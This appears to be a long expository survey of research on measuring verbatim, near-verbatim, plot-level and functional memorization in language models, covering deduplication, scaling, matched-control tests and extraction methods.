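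Deduplication worked less well on the most repeated text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* tested the same models on passages grouped by how often they occurred in the original corpus. For passages with fewer than 35 copies, removing exact duplicates cut the memorization rate from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. But passages with at least 408 copies were still much easier to extract than the rest, even from models trained on the deduplicated data. The researchers suspected that deduplication had missed many slightly different copies.

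Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-duplicates contribute to memorization. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens, made altered versions of each, and trained four existing models further on data containing them. They then worked out how many exact copies would have caused the same amount of memorization.

A version with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. With half of the tokens replaced, it still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, versions with one random token inserted after every 20 counted for 0.83. It made little difference whether the replacement words preserved the meaning. The models seem to have pieced the original together from the wording the versions shared, which Shilov and colleagues call *mosaic memory*.

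Near-duplicates are common in real data. In SlimPajama, a training corpus whose developers had already removed duplicate documents, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies has on average another 3,000 that differ in up to 10 percent of their tokens. If each near-duplicate counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, together they equal 1,800 exact copies. Deleting all but one of the exact copies would then leave almost two-thirds of the original exposure. This estimate is rough because it assumes that natural near-duplicates have the same effect as the artificial ones.

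What counts as a duplicate may also depend on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared how documents and their translations would change a model's weights during training. In stronger models, a text and its translation pushed the weights in similar directions, while in weak models their effects were little more alike than those of two unrelated texts. Kazdan and colleagues also searched about 190 million web documents and found that documents with similar meanings are much more common in very large collections than smaller samples would suggest.

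This may only appear to conflict with the finding that shared wording matters far more than shared meaning. Shilov and colleagues used small models and tested memorization of exact passages, while Kazdan and colleagues measured changes to the weights and didn't test for copying. A German translation could reinforce the information a model stores about a story without helping it reproduce the English wording.

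### Fine-tuning and filling in gaps

The log-linear trend doesn't fit every kind of training. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same million sequences from each of three datasets. The memorization rate followed a power law, in which a tenfold increase in size multiplies the rate by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed number of points:

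rate = c × Nᵇ

| Fine-tuning data | Exponent b | 95% confidence interval | Effect of a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.72 | 2.7 times the rate |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 | 2.5 times the rate |
| General web text | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 6.8 times the rate |

All three exponents are below 1, so memorization grew more slowly than model size. The power law fitted better than a log-linear relation on every dataset, but five model sizes leave a lot of uncertainty, especially for code and conversations. The larger models mostly added to what the smaller ones had memorized. The largest model also memorized between 93 and 95 percent of the sequences that the smallest model had memorized.

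To separate the effect of repetition from ease of learning, Borkar and colleagues also matched memorized sequences with others that the original model predicted about as well and learned about as fast. On most datasets, the memorized sequences shared many more 8-grams with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical web pages, memorized sequences typically had about 4,700 matches, compared with 35 for the others. Ease of learning therefore can't explain the whole effect of repetition in fine-tuning either.

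How a model trains on each copy can also change the curve. Some developers, especially those building coding models, use *fill-in-the-middle* training, which moves a section from the middle of a document to the end so that the model learns to predict it from the text on both sides. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compared this with ordinary training in two otherwise matched 3-billion-parameter models. Both trained on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times.

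The test gave each model 100 tokens from a book and computed the extraction probability of the next 32. The ordinary model reached a probability of 0.1 percent for 3,279 passages (about 1 percent of those tested), and the fill-in-the-middle model did so for 2,230 (about 0.7 percent). As the number of copies increased, the rate with ordinary training rose quickly at first and then leveled off, much like the older log-linear trend. With fill-in-the-middle training, it rose roughly linearly and was higher than the ordinary model's at 128 copies.

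Von Arx and Dieudonné think this is because fill-in-the-middle training splits each copy at different points, so the model doesn't train on the same sequence every time. The longer the passage the model had to reproduce, the more copies it took for fill-in-the-middle training to overtake ordinary training. Testing only one length or one number of copies could therefore have made either method look safer.

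### Larger models trained on far more data

Developers have increased both model size and the amount of training data, which affect copying in opposite ways. Data has often grown faster. Meta trained Llama 1 on about 1 trillion tokens, according to Kazdan and colleagues, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, according to Wei and colleagues. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, while 15 trillion tokens of text take up roughly 60 terabytes, nearly 4,000 times as much. Such a model can memorize only a small fraction of its corpus, and that fraction has to shrink as the corpus grows.

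The average memorization rate can fall even as models get larger. OPT 66B, a Meta model from 2022, memorized a smaller share of the Pile than GPT-Neo 125M, which is about 500 times smaller. OPT's developers had both removed duplicates and left out parts of the Pile, so *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* could not establish which change lowered the rate. The falling rates of successive Gemma models are also hard to attribute to a single cause.

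The average copying rate can also fall while a model copies particular texts more. Suppose 1 percent of the passages in a corpus are heavily repeated, and a model can complete half of them and 0.1 percent of the rest. Its average rate is 0.6 percent. A later model trains on ten times as many passages, but nearly all the new ones are ordinary web pages, so only 0.1 percent are heavily repeated. If it can complete 80 percent of those and 0.02 percent of the rest, its average rate is 0.1 percent. This is a sixth of the earlier average, although the later model copies the heavily repeated passages more reliably. A test on a uniform sample, like the one Google used for VaultGemma, would mostly detect the fall.

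Llama 3.1 70B is only slightly larger than Llama 1 65B and was trained on far more text, but it memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book, while the older model memorized about a third. If both corpora had contained the same number of copies, the newer model should have memorized less, because the copies would have made up a smaller share of its training text. The newer corpus may have contained more copies and quotations, or Meta may have used the book late in training. Huang and colleagues also found that better models memorize more from the same exposure. Meta hasn't published the corpus, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

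Hubble provides some evidence that fame alone isn't enough to make models memorize a book. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often, expecting the models to memorize the popular ones better because other documents discuss them. The 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter models showed only a slight one. The researchers had removed other documents containing the same passages, so the popular books lacked the extra copies and quotations they would normally have on the web. This suggests that models memorize famous books mainly because their text is repeated often. Fame might still matter more in models much larger than 8 billion parameters, which Hubble didn't test.

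## When matching text is not evidence of memorization

If a model counts from one to one hundred, its output will match thousands of web pages word for word. The training corpus almost certainly contained that sequence, and it is longer than 50 tokens. But a model that has learned to count could produce it without memorizing a copy, so the match isn't evidence of memorization.

A match is also not evidence of memorization if the text was in the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia articles and told it to repeat those tokens exactly. It succeeded for 70.1 percent of 3,000 articles from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 articles newer than that data. Because it did about as well on the newer articles, the 70.1 percent should not be read as an extraction rate.

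The problem is harder to spot with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a test that searches for any prompt, even gibberish, that makes a model produce a given text. If the prompt has fewer tokens than the text, the text counts as memorized. Cooper and colleagues tried a version of this test on Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token Gretzky quotation. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token sentence by the basketball player Jalen Brunson. The model could not have memorized that sentence, because Brunson said it during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended.

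The model can't have memorized Brunson's sentence, so passing the test doesn't show that it memorized Gretzky's, although it may well have. The search put several of Brunson's own words into the prompt, and nothing in the method prevents this. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked their test on random strings and new articles and found no false positives, but they ran those checks only on Pythia models, not on the models used for their main results.

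### The case against completion tests

Cases like these support a more general argument:

1. Models can complete some passages word for word that weren't in their training data.
2. A model can't have memorized a passage that wasn't in its training data.
3. Models can therefore complete passages that they haven't memorized.
4. Completing a passage therefore doesn't prove that a model has memorized it.

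The argument depends on its first premise, because the second is true by definition and the rest follows. The main evidence for the first premise comes from Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained GPT-2-style models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these 50-token sequences. The researchers then deleted the completed sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

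When Liu and colleagues deleted only exact copies of the sequences from the training data, the new model could still complete up to 40 percent of them. When they deleted every 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the new model could complete about 1 percent. For example, a line from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech could be completed after the exact deletion but not after the stricter one, while a list that runs "Part I, Part II, Part III" could be completed after either.

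To find the cause, Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for text similar to a random sample of the surviving sequences, and they found near-duplicates of every sequence in the sample. When they used stricter filters, fewer of the surviving sequences were famous quotations and more were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the exact-deletion experiment with OLMo 2 1B. Many of the sequences this model memorized were software licenses and other boilerplate, which usually exist in many slightly different versions.

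These near-duplicates undermine the first premise. If the corpus contains King's line with different punctuation, the model has trained on the line in any sense that matters to a reader or a copyright owner. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat a passage as part of the training data if the corpus contains any text within a set distance of it. They object that Liu and colleagues treated text as unseen without removing its near-duplicates.

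This objection is stronger against the 40 percent figure than the 1 percent figure, because a near-duplicate can get past the stricter filter only if its changes break up every run of five tokens. But the sequences that passed that filter were mostly simple patterns, which a good test shouldn't count as memorized anyway.

Liu and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion than the argument above. They say that extraction requires both a completion and proof that the text was in the training data, and they mainly criticize using shared n-grams to decide whether it was. In another experiment, they took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 garbled copies of each. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce a text after seeing only copies in which random tokens had replaced about half of the original ones. An n-gram search of the fine-tuning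 data would have found no copy of the text.

That result also suggests that Goldfish Loss, the token-skipping method that Apertus's developers used, may not prevent memorization if the corpus contains several versions of a passage and the skipped tokens fall in different places in each.

### Guessing and recalling

A model can also guess text that was in its training data. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier studied 64-token passages from the Pile whose second half Pythia models could produce from the first. They classified a passage as guessed if it follows a counting or repeating pattern, or if most of the second half can be inferred from the first, and as recalled otherwise. One guessed passage is drawing code whose lines differ only in their numbers, and it has just two copies in the Pile. A passage from a news article about the Germanwings plane crash, which has 783 copies,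 was classified as recalled.

Dentan and colleagues then trained small neural networks to classify passages into these categories using the models' attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. The networks distinguished guessed, recalled and non-memorized passages much more reliably than they distinguished the categories of an older, four-way scheme. This suggests that models produce guessed and recalled text in different ways. But the higher reliability is partly a result of the definitions, because the definition of a guess relies on repeated wording, which attention weights also tend to link.

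In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues similarly separate the information a model stores about its particular training data from what it has learned about the process that produces such data. They estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits of the first kind per parameter, which would be 3.6 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. We can't tell from this total which passages the model has memorized.

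### Training with and without the passage

The most direct way to separate memorization from predictability is to train some models with a passage and others without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the *counterfactual memorization* of a document x as:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

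Accuracy here is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the true text before them. Suppose models trained on a recipe predict 90 percent of its tokens correctly, and models that never saw it predict 35 percent. The recipe's score is the difference, 0.55. For a list of the numbers from one to one hundred, both groups would predict nearly every token correctly, so the score would be close to zero.

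Comparing one model trained on a document with one trained without it isn't enough, because training involves chance and the two can differ for reasons unrelated to the document. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. This let them score every document with the same 400 models.

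Documents with unusual text, such as tables, capital letters or several languages, had the highest scores. News reports of particular events often had intermediate scores. Stock-option notices that differed mainly in the company's name scored only about 0.04, because a model could learn the template from the other notices.

The method is too expensive for large models because it requires training hundreds of versions of the model being tested. Zhang and colleagues used models with only about 112 million parameters each. Outsiders usually can't train even one version of a leading commercial model, because they don't have the data.

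Counterfactual memorization also gives misleadingly low scores to text with many copies. Among about 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). If a novel occurs a thousand times in a corpus, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so the novel's score could be near zero even if the model can recite it. To avoid this, a tester would have to remove every copy and, like Liu and colleagues, decide what counts as one.

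The Hubble experiment avoided most of these difficulties by inserting randomly chosen passages into the training data and leaving comparable ones out. But this method works only for passages that the developers select before training.

### A threshold based on unseen text

Cooper and colleagues use a cheaper comparison that needs only one model. Instead of comparing models that did and didn't see a passage, a tester compares passages that one model did and didn't see:

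1. Collect passages to test, called candidates, and comparable passages that the model can't have seen, called controls. They should have the same kind of source, format and length.
2. Score all of them in exactly the same way, for example by their extraction probability.
3. Choose an acceptable false positive rate, and use the controls' scores to set a threshold that unseen text would pass no more often than that.
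4. Claim memorization only for candidates that score above the threshold.

Earlier studies had made similar comparisons as rough checks. Hayes and colleagues, for example, compared Enron emails with spam, but they didn't use the spam to decide which emails counted as memorized.

The new procedure is a *conformal test*, a standard statistical method based on ranking. Each candidate gets a p-value, where N is the number of controls:

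p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

Suppose a tester has 19 controls, and the two highest extraction probabilities among them are 0.03 and 0.004. If a candidate has a probability of 0.02, one control scores at least as high, so p = (1 + 1) / (19 + 1) = 0.10. If the candidate were another unseen passage, it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would come first or second 10 percent of the time.

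A tester can claim that the model memorized this candidate at a false positive rate of 10 percent, but not at 5 percent, because the candidate would then have to score above the highest control score, 0.03. A candidate with a probability of 0.2 would pass, with p = 1/20 = 0.05, the lowest p-value possible with 19 controls. A tester needs at least 999 controls to make claims at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

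The test handles the earlier cases without special rules. If the prompt tells the model to repeat a text, the controls score as high as the candidates, so the threshold rises and no candidate exceeds it. The same happens with number sequences if the controls are equally predictable.

The false positive rate applies to each passage separately. Someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages at a rate of 0.1 percent should expect about five false claims.

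### Ten tokens or fifty

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ends, and the controls were 5,000 from articles dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and continued by greedy decoding. The table shows how often it reproduced the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly. The false positive floor, calculated from the controls, is the rate at which the test would flag unseen passages.

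| Length of suffix | Candidates reproduced | False positive floor | Floor as a share of the candidates' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

At ten tokens, or about seven words, predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. Someone who tested only training text would have attributed all 7.54 percent to memorization. At 50 tokens, the floor comes from a single control that turned out to contain older text, so the true floor is probably lower. These results support the usual 50-token minimum, at least for encyclopedia articles.

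Testers can choose the false positive rate by setting a threshold on extraction probability, which they can't do with greedy decoding. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, a ten-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token suffix needed about one in 112,000. After subtracting the false positive rate, Cooper and colleagues found memorization in 1.06 percent of passages with the short suffix and 2.64 percent with the long one. The long suffixes were better evidence of memorization, although the model reproduced far fewer of them by greedy decoding.

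For this model and this kind of text, the common threshold of 0.1 percent for 50-token suffixes is therefore stricter than necessary to rule out predictable text.

The comparison can also show whether larger models memorize more or just predict better. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, after the same subtraction, 7.62 percent of passages counted as memorized for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, 9.08 percent for the 13-billion version and 11.38 percent for the 32-billion version. Each model had its own threshold based on the same controls, so better general prediction can't easily explain the increase. At a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent, however, the two larger models were nearly equal at 3.7 percent.

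### Matched books

Cooper and colleagues paired four books in Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors, published after the model's training cutoff. As in their earlier study, they computed extraction probabilities for overlapping 50-token passages throughout each book. For each pair, they set the threshold at the highest probability of any passage in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. The table shows how much of each older book lies in passages above that threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model.

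| Book in the training data | Newer book by the same author | Threshold | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

For a 50-token passage, a probability threshold of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average (geometric mean) probability of about 0.38 per token. No passage of prose original to *The Secret of Secrets* met this threshold, but passages covering more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* did. Passages that met the usual threshold of 0.1 percent covered only about 10 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, so that threshold misses most of what the model has memorized.

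The thresholds for books have no false positive rate, because the passages overlap and aren't random samples. Each threshold depends on the most predictable passage in one newer book. Comparing each book with a newer one could also exaggerate memorization. For example, Llama 3.1 had probably seen reviews and summaries of *The Da Vinci Code*, which would make its names and events easier to predict, but it can't have seen any for the newer novel. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because 55.6 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed when Cooper and colleagues required probabilities 100,000 times as high as the threshold.

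### Memorized but out of reach

Most of the text counted as memorized would never appear in practice. Only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* lies in passages with at least a 95 percent chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts. Another 56 percent counts as memorized but would take more attempts to reach that chance. Allowing up to five token edits raises the 12.3 percent to 18.7 percent.

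Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that a passage is *extractably memorized* only if it meets two conditions:

- **It is memorized.** Its score is above a threshold set by a matched comparison.
- **Someone could realistically extract it.** A fixed procedure generates it within a stated number of attempts, with a stated probability such as 95 percent.

Counting to one hundred fails the first condition, even if a model does it reliably. A passage from *The Da Vinci Code* to which the model assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ meets the first condition but fails the second if the tester relies on random sampling.

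Other procedures can sometimes recover such passages. The beam search for near-copies, which uses relatively little compute, recovered exact text covering 10.4 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, including 1.8 percent of the book that random sampling would probably not produce within 100,000 attempts.

The definition does not specify the number of attempts, and 100,000 is only Cooper and colleagues' example. Two research groups could agree on what a model has memorized and still report very different rates of extractable memorization, so the rate means little unless they also report the number of attempts and the procedure.

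### The difficulty of finding matched controls

The comparison depends on controls that are unseen and similar to the candidates. Even a recently published book can contain text the model has seen. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama 3.1 had almost certainly trained on. Cooper and colleagues removed such quotations before setting the thresholds for books, because a single memorized line could have pushed a threshold close to 1.

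Of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls, 12 contained older text. Removing them raised the measured memorization from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest false positive rate these controls allow, about 0.02 percent. Including such controls by mistake makes the test too cautious, which can hide memorization but can't create false evidence of it.

If the controls are poorly matched and harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold will be too low, and ordinary predictable text will count as memorized. New Wikipedia articles used as controls may cause this problem when they describe events absent from the model's training data.

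Changing one word in a passage from the training data produces a close match, but it creates a different bias. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports a test of 92 sentences from a training corpus, each paired with a version that differed by one content word. The researchers checked that the altered versions didn't occur in the corpus. The models predicted the original better in 92 to 100 percent of pairs, and a typical original was about 1.5 times as probable per token as its altered version. For a 20-token sentence, that makes the original about 3,000 times as probable.

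The paper attributes the gap to fluency, not memorization. Jane Austen wrote "quite a week", and a model trained on a lot of English will assign this a higher probability than "rather a week" whether or not it has memorized the sentence. The gap also did not grow with the number of copies in the training data, as it should have if memorization were the cause. Comparing any well-written sentence with an edited version of it can therefore make the original look memorized.

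Some texts have no close equivalent to compare them with. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use recent mysteries by other writers or a wide range of new prose. Cooper and colleagues accept such substitutes if the tester describes them clearly and qualifies the claim. As a precaution, the tester can use the strictest threshold from several comparisons, as Cooper and colleagues did when they applied the 10⁻²¹ threshold from *The Da Vinci Code* to the other books. A stricter threshold can miss memorized passages, but it makes a false claim of memorization less likely.

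## Copying that these measures miss

GPT-4.1 scored zero for near-verbatim recall of *A Game of Thrones*, but its text reused characters and events from the novel. In the novel, a shadow comes out of the wood and stands before Ser Waymar Royce, "gaunt and hard as old bones, with flesh pale as milk". In GPT-4.1's version, a shadow comes out of the trees, "tall and gaunt, its armor pale as bone", and Ser Waymar fights the Others while Will watches. For every book and all four models, Ahmed and colleagues often saw plot elements, themes and names from the source in the models' new text. However, they read only samples and warn against drawing strong conclusions.

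A score of zero does not prove that a text is original. Tests based on wording can also miss copied computer code, and they can miss memorized text if the model generates one wrong token or the tester uses the wrong prompt. Not all of these cases should count as memorization.

### Plots and characters

In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tested for copied plots and characters. They chose 118 copyrighted novels with published study guides and used GPT-4 to list about twenty important events from each guide's summary. They gave a model the beginning of a story based on one of these events and asked it to write an original story. A second model checked which listed events occurred in the story, and a program searched for the names of the novel's characters, leaving out any in the prompt. A story counted as copying events if it contained more than five from the list, and as copying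 characters if it contained more than three.

The table shows the share of outputs that counted as copies. For literal copying, the model was given 200 words of a novel, and its continuation counted as a copy if its ROUGE-L score against the next 50 words was above 0.8.

| Model | Literal | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
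| Llama 3 70B, exact copies blocked | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat version | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

These models are old, but the results show that literal copying can fall even when event copying does not. The third row uses the filter from Ippolito and colleagues' study, which almost eliminated literal copying but made no real difference to the copying of plots and characters. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, literal copying fell while event copying more than doubled. Chat training reduced all three rates for Llama 3 70B. For Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, it cut literal copying from 1.0 to 0.1 percent but raised event copying from 1.3 to 2.0 percent.

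The columns can't be compared, because the literal test used different books, prompts and thresholds. The event scores are also rough. People who checked a sample disagreed with about a third of the events that the second model had reported. A story that starts from a scene in a novel may reach some of the same events by chance. Running the test on novels published after the models were trained would show how often this happens.

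Knowing a plot is arguably ordinary learning. People who have read a novel can retell it, and a model needs the same knowledge to help a student with an essay. In *CopyBench*, models that copied more also tended to answer more questions about the books correctly. Llama 3's score on these questions rose from 18.6 out of 100 with 8 billion parameters to 40.0 with 70 billion. US copyright law doesn't protect facts or ideas, and definitions of memorization that require specific text also exclude them.

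Copyright covers more than wording. In 1930, a US court explained that otherwise "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations", and courts still follow that ruling. Anyone may use the premise of a boy at a school for wizards, but a detailed sequence of events with the same characters may be protected. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) points out that a model can memorize text without infringing copyright, and can infringe without reproducing any text verbatim. Chen and colleagues note that paraphrasing a source's facts without credit may be plagiarism but not infringement, and that a long quotation may infringe even when proper credit keeps it from being plagiarism.

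*Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), a study of how well models write in Urdu, used GPT-5.4 to compare models' stories with well-known originals. The study counted a story as memorization if it closely matched the original in at least two of plot, theme and resolution. All three models retold "The Tortoise and the Hare" with complete plot overlap. A person asked for that story would also have the tortoise win, so the overlap shows only that the models know the fable. A tester should therefore report copied plots separately from memorized text and say how detailed the overlap is.

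### Paraphrases and translations

A paraphrase can follow its source much more closely than a retold plot does. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025), a study of fine-tuning, borrows three categories from research on plagiarism. Verbatim plagiarism copies the words, paraphrase plagiarism replaces words, reorders them, or translates the text into another language and back, and idea plagiarism condenses or expands the main points. Exact search and edit distance would miss a translated copy, which may share no run of words with its source. *OWL* (2025) addresses this by testing what models recall across languages with translated passages from copyrighted books.

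Researchers compare meanings by using a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) shows why comparing meanings can matter. The researchers generated 100,000 outputs with OLMo 2 13B and searched the examples used for the model's later training for the closest match to each output. Memorization seemed negligible when they measured it by edit distance, but trivial differences had hidden cases that they think any reasonable person would call memorized.

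Similar embeddings are weak evidence of copying, because two unrelated weather reports can have similar embeddings. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that suppresses memorized text by adjusting a model's internal activity as it generates text. At a weak setting, Pythia 2.8B produced fewer exact copies, but the share of outputs that were similar to the source without matching it exactly rose from 30.7 to 35.6 percent. Some exact copies may have become near-copies. According to the paper, its measure can't separate leaked information from legitimate similarity.

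A sentence-by-sentence paraphrase of a distinctive text should count as memorization in a broad sense, because a model could hardly write one without storing the source in some detail. To show that the model stored the source, a tester would need the same kind of matched comparison as for exact text.

### Code that does the same thing

Programmers can rename the variables in a piece of code and rearrange its steps without changing what it does. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for models that do this with their training data. They worked with functions, which are self-contained pieces of a program that perform one task. A function from the training data counts as *functionally memorized* if it meets three conditions:

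- **Same behavior.** The model's version gives the same results as the original on at least 80 percent of test inputs.
- **Different text.** The two versions have a BLEU score below 0.75.
- **No match from a reference model.** A similar model that didn't train on the function fails to produce an equivalent one.

The researchers used earlier saved copies of the same models, from before the training stage that included the code, as reference models. Both the later and earlier models got the first line of each function, which gives its name and inputs, and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but not the description of what the function does. An AI coding agent then wrote about ten sets of inputs for each function, ran the original function and both models' versions on them, and compared the results. This produced a clear answer for about 90 percent of the functions.

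In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. Olmo 3 32B wrote a function with a completely different structure and a BLEU score of 0.26, but its results agreed with the original's in 80 percent of the tests. The earlier version of the model wrote unrelated code that agreed in none. Values like these can't be worked out from a function's name, so the agreement is strong evidence of memorization.

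Olmo 3 32B functionally memorized between 1.0 and 3.4 percent of functions, depending on the programming language and dataset. The range was 0.7 to 2.8 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.3 to 0.5 percent for two older code models. Meeus and colleagues kept only functions that another model classified as containing meaningful logic, such as business rules, so these rates don't apply to code in general.

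Text comparison missed 92.2 percent of the functions that the behavior tests flagged. Of the functions flagged for similar text, 66.9 percent didn't behave like the original, often because the shared text was only boilerplate or comments. Developers auditing a code model therefore need both tests.

The behavior tests take two to five minutes per function. Asking a language model whether two functions are equivalent is faster, and the best model found 68 percent of the equivalent functions while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. But only about 2 percent of the functions in that test were equivalent, so roughly four in ten of the model's flags would be wrong.

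Some apparent functional memorization may be general programming skill. The later version of each model had also trained on a lot of other code, and Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that it may have become better at programming. They also found that functions reproduced only in behavior had an average of 83 close equivalents with different wording in the training data, compared with 14 for functions the model didn't reproduce. This is consistent with memorization from many variants, but a model would also learn a general technique by seeing many versions of a task. Reproducing the behavior of a function that sorts a list is ordinary learning, but reproducing a company's secret pricing rules exposes what the company wanted to protect, even if no line of code matches.

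### One wrong token

One wrong token can make a model fail the greedy test, as the Pythia 12B example showed. Chen and Shokri illustrate this in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* with an invented training sentence, "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Given everything up to "456", the model continues with "666". Given the 7 as well, it correctly adds "89". Its only error is ranking 6 above 7 at one position, but it then has to continue from that 6, so it also gets the last two digits wrong.

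Chen and Shokri propose a measure called *k/n-correction*. The tester supplies the true text before each of the n suffix tokens, as in teacher forcing, and counts the number, k, of correct tokens that are not the model's first choice. For Alice's last three digits, k is 1 and n is 3. A passage passes the greedy test only if k is zero.

They applied this to the last ten tokens of 7,000 passages from the Pile. For Pythia 6.9B, k was zero for 10.5 percent of the passages, one for 8.2 percent and two for 10.6 percent. Chen and Shokri call the other 89.5 percent, which had at least one error, partially memorized.

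That label is far too broad, because it covers every passage that fails the greedy test, including a few in which the model got all ten tokens wrong. The average passage had about four errors in ten tokens. That error rate is weak evidence of memorization, since a model can also guess many of the tokens in text it has never seen. Chen and Shokri's main results include no count for unseen text, so the 89.5 percent is not an estimate of how much memorized text greedy tests miss.

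The passages with one or two errors are better candidates, and Chen and Shokri tried to recover them with a method called *membership decoding*. At each step, it takes the 20 most probable next tokens and compares their probabilities with those from a much smaller model, which has memorized less. It then picks the token with the highest score:

score = 2 × P(target model) / (1.5 × P(small model) + 0.5)

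Suppose the target model gives the digit 6 a probability of 0.45 and the digit 7 a probability of 0.40, while the small model gives them 0.40 and 0.05. The scores are 0.82 for the 6 and 1.39 for the 7. Greedy decoding would choose the 6, but membership decoding chooses the 7 because the target model gives it a much higher probability than the small model does.

With Pythia 6.9B, this method recovered on average 9.1 percent of the passages with one error and 0.2 percent of those with two. It also failed on about 13 percent of the passages that greedy decoding gets right, because it sometimes replaced a correct token. By a rough calculation, these losses cancel out the gains, so an attacker would need both methods to extract more than with greedy decoding alone.

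A passage that a model has stored should count as memorized even if the model ranks one of its tokens second. Such passages hardly need a new category, because extraction probability already covers them. Extraction probability also distinguishes a second-place token with a probability of 40 percent from one with a probability of 0.01 percent, which k doesn't.

### Prompts that nobody tried

A low score can also mean that the tester used the wrong prompt. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* examined the effect of placing other text before the prefix, as when a chatbot adds a retrieved document to a question. The researchers took 50,000 random passages from the web pages in the Pile and computed the probability that each of three chat models would continue a passage correctly for 32 tokens. They scored each passage alone, after the most similar document in a collection of about 68,000, and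 after the least similar one. A passage counted as extractable if its probability was above about one in nine million.

With 32-token prefixes, the chat version of Llama 3 8B could reproduce 116 passages without the added document and 95 with a similar one. The reported overlap implies that 88 passages were in both groups, and that the model could reproduce 28 only without the document and 7 only with it. The results were more stable with 128-token prefixes, where the totals were 659 and 672 and about 635 passages were in both groups.

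Most passages that changed groups were close to the threshold, but some changes were large. Given the first lines of John Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", the model had about a one in 1.7 billion chance of producing the next 32 tokens. Given an online discussion about a word for people who love silence, a prompt that someone looking for memorized poetry is unlikely to try, the chance of producing the same tokens was about one in 6,700.

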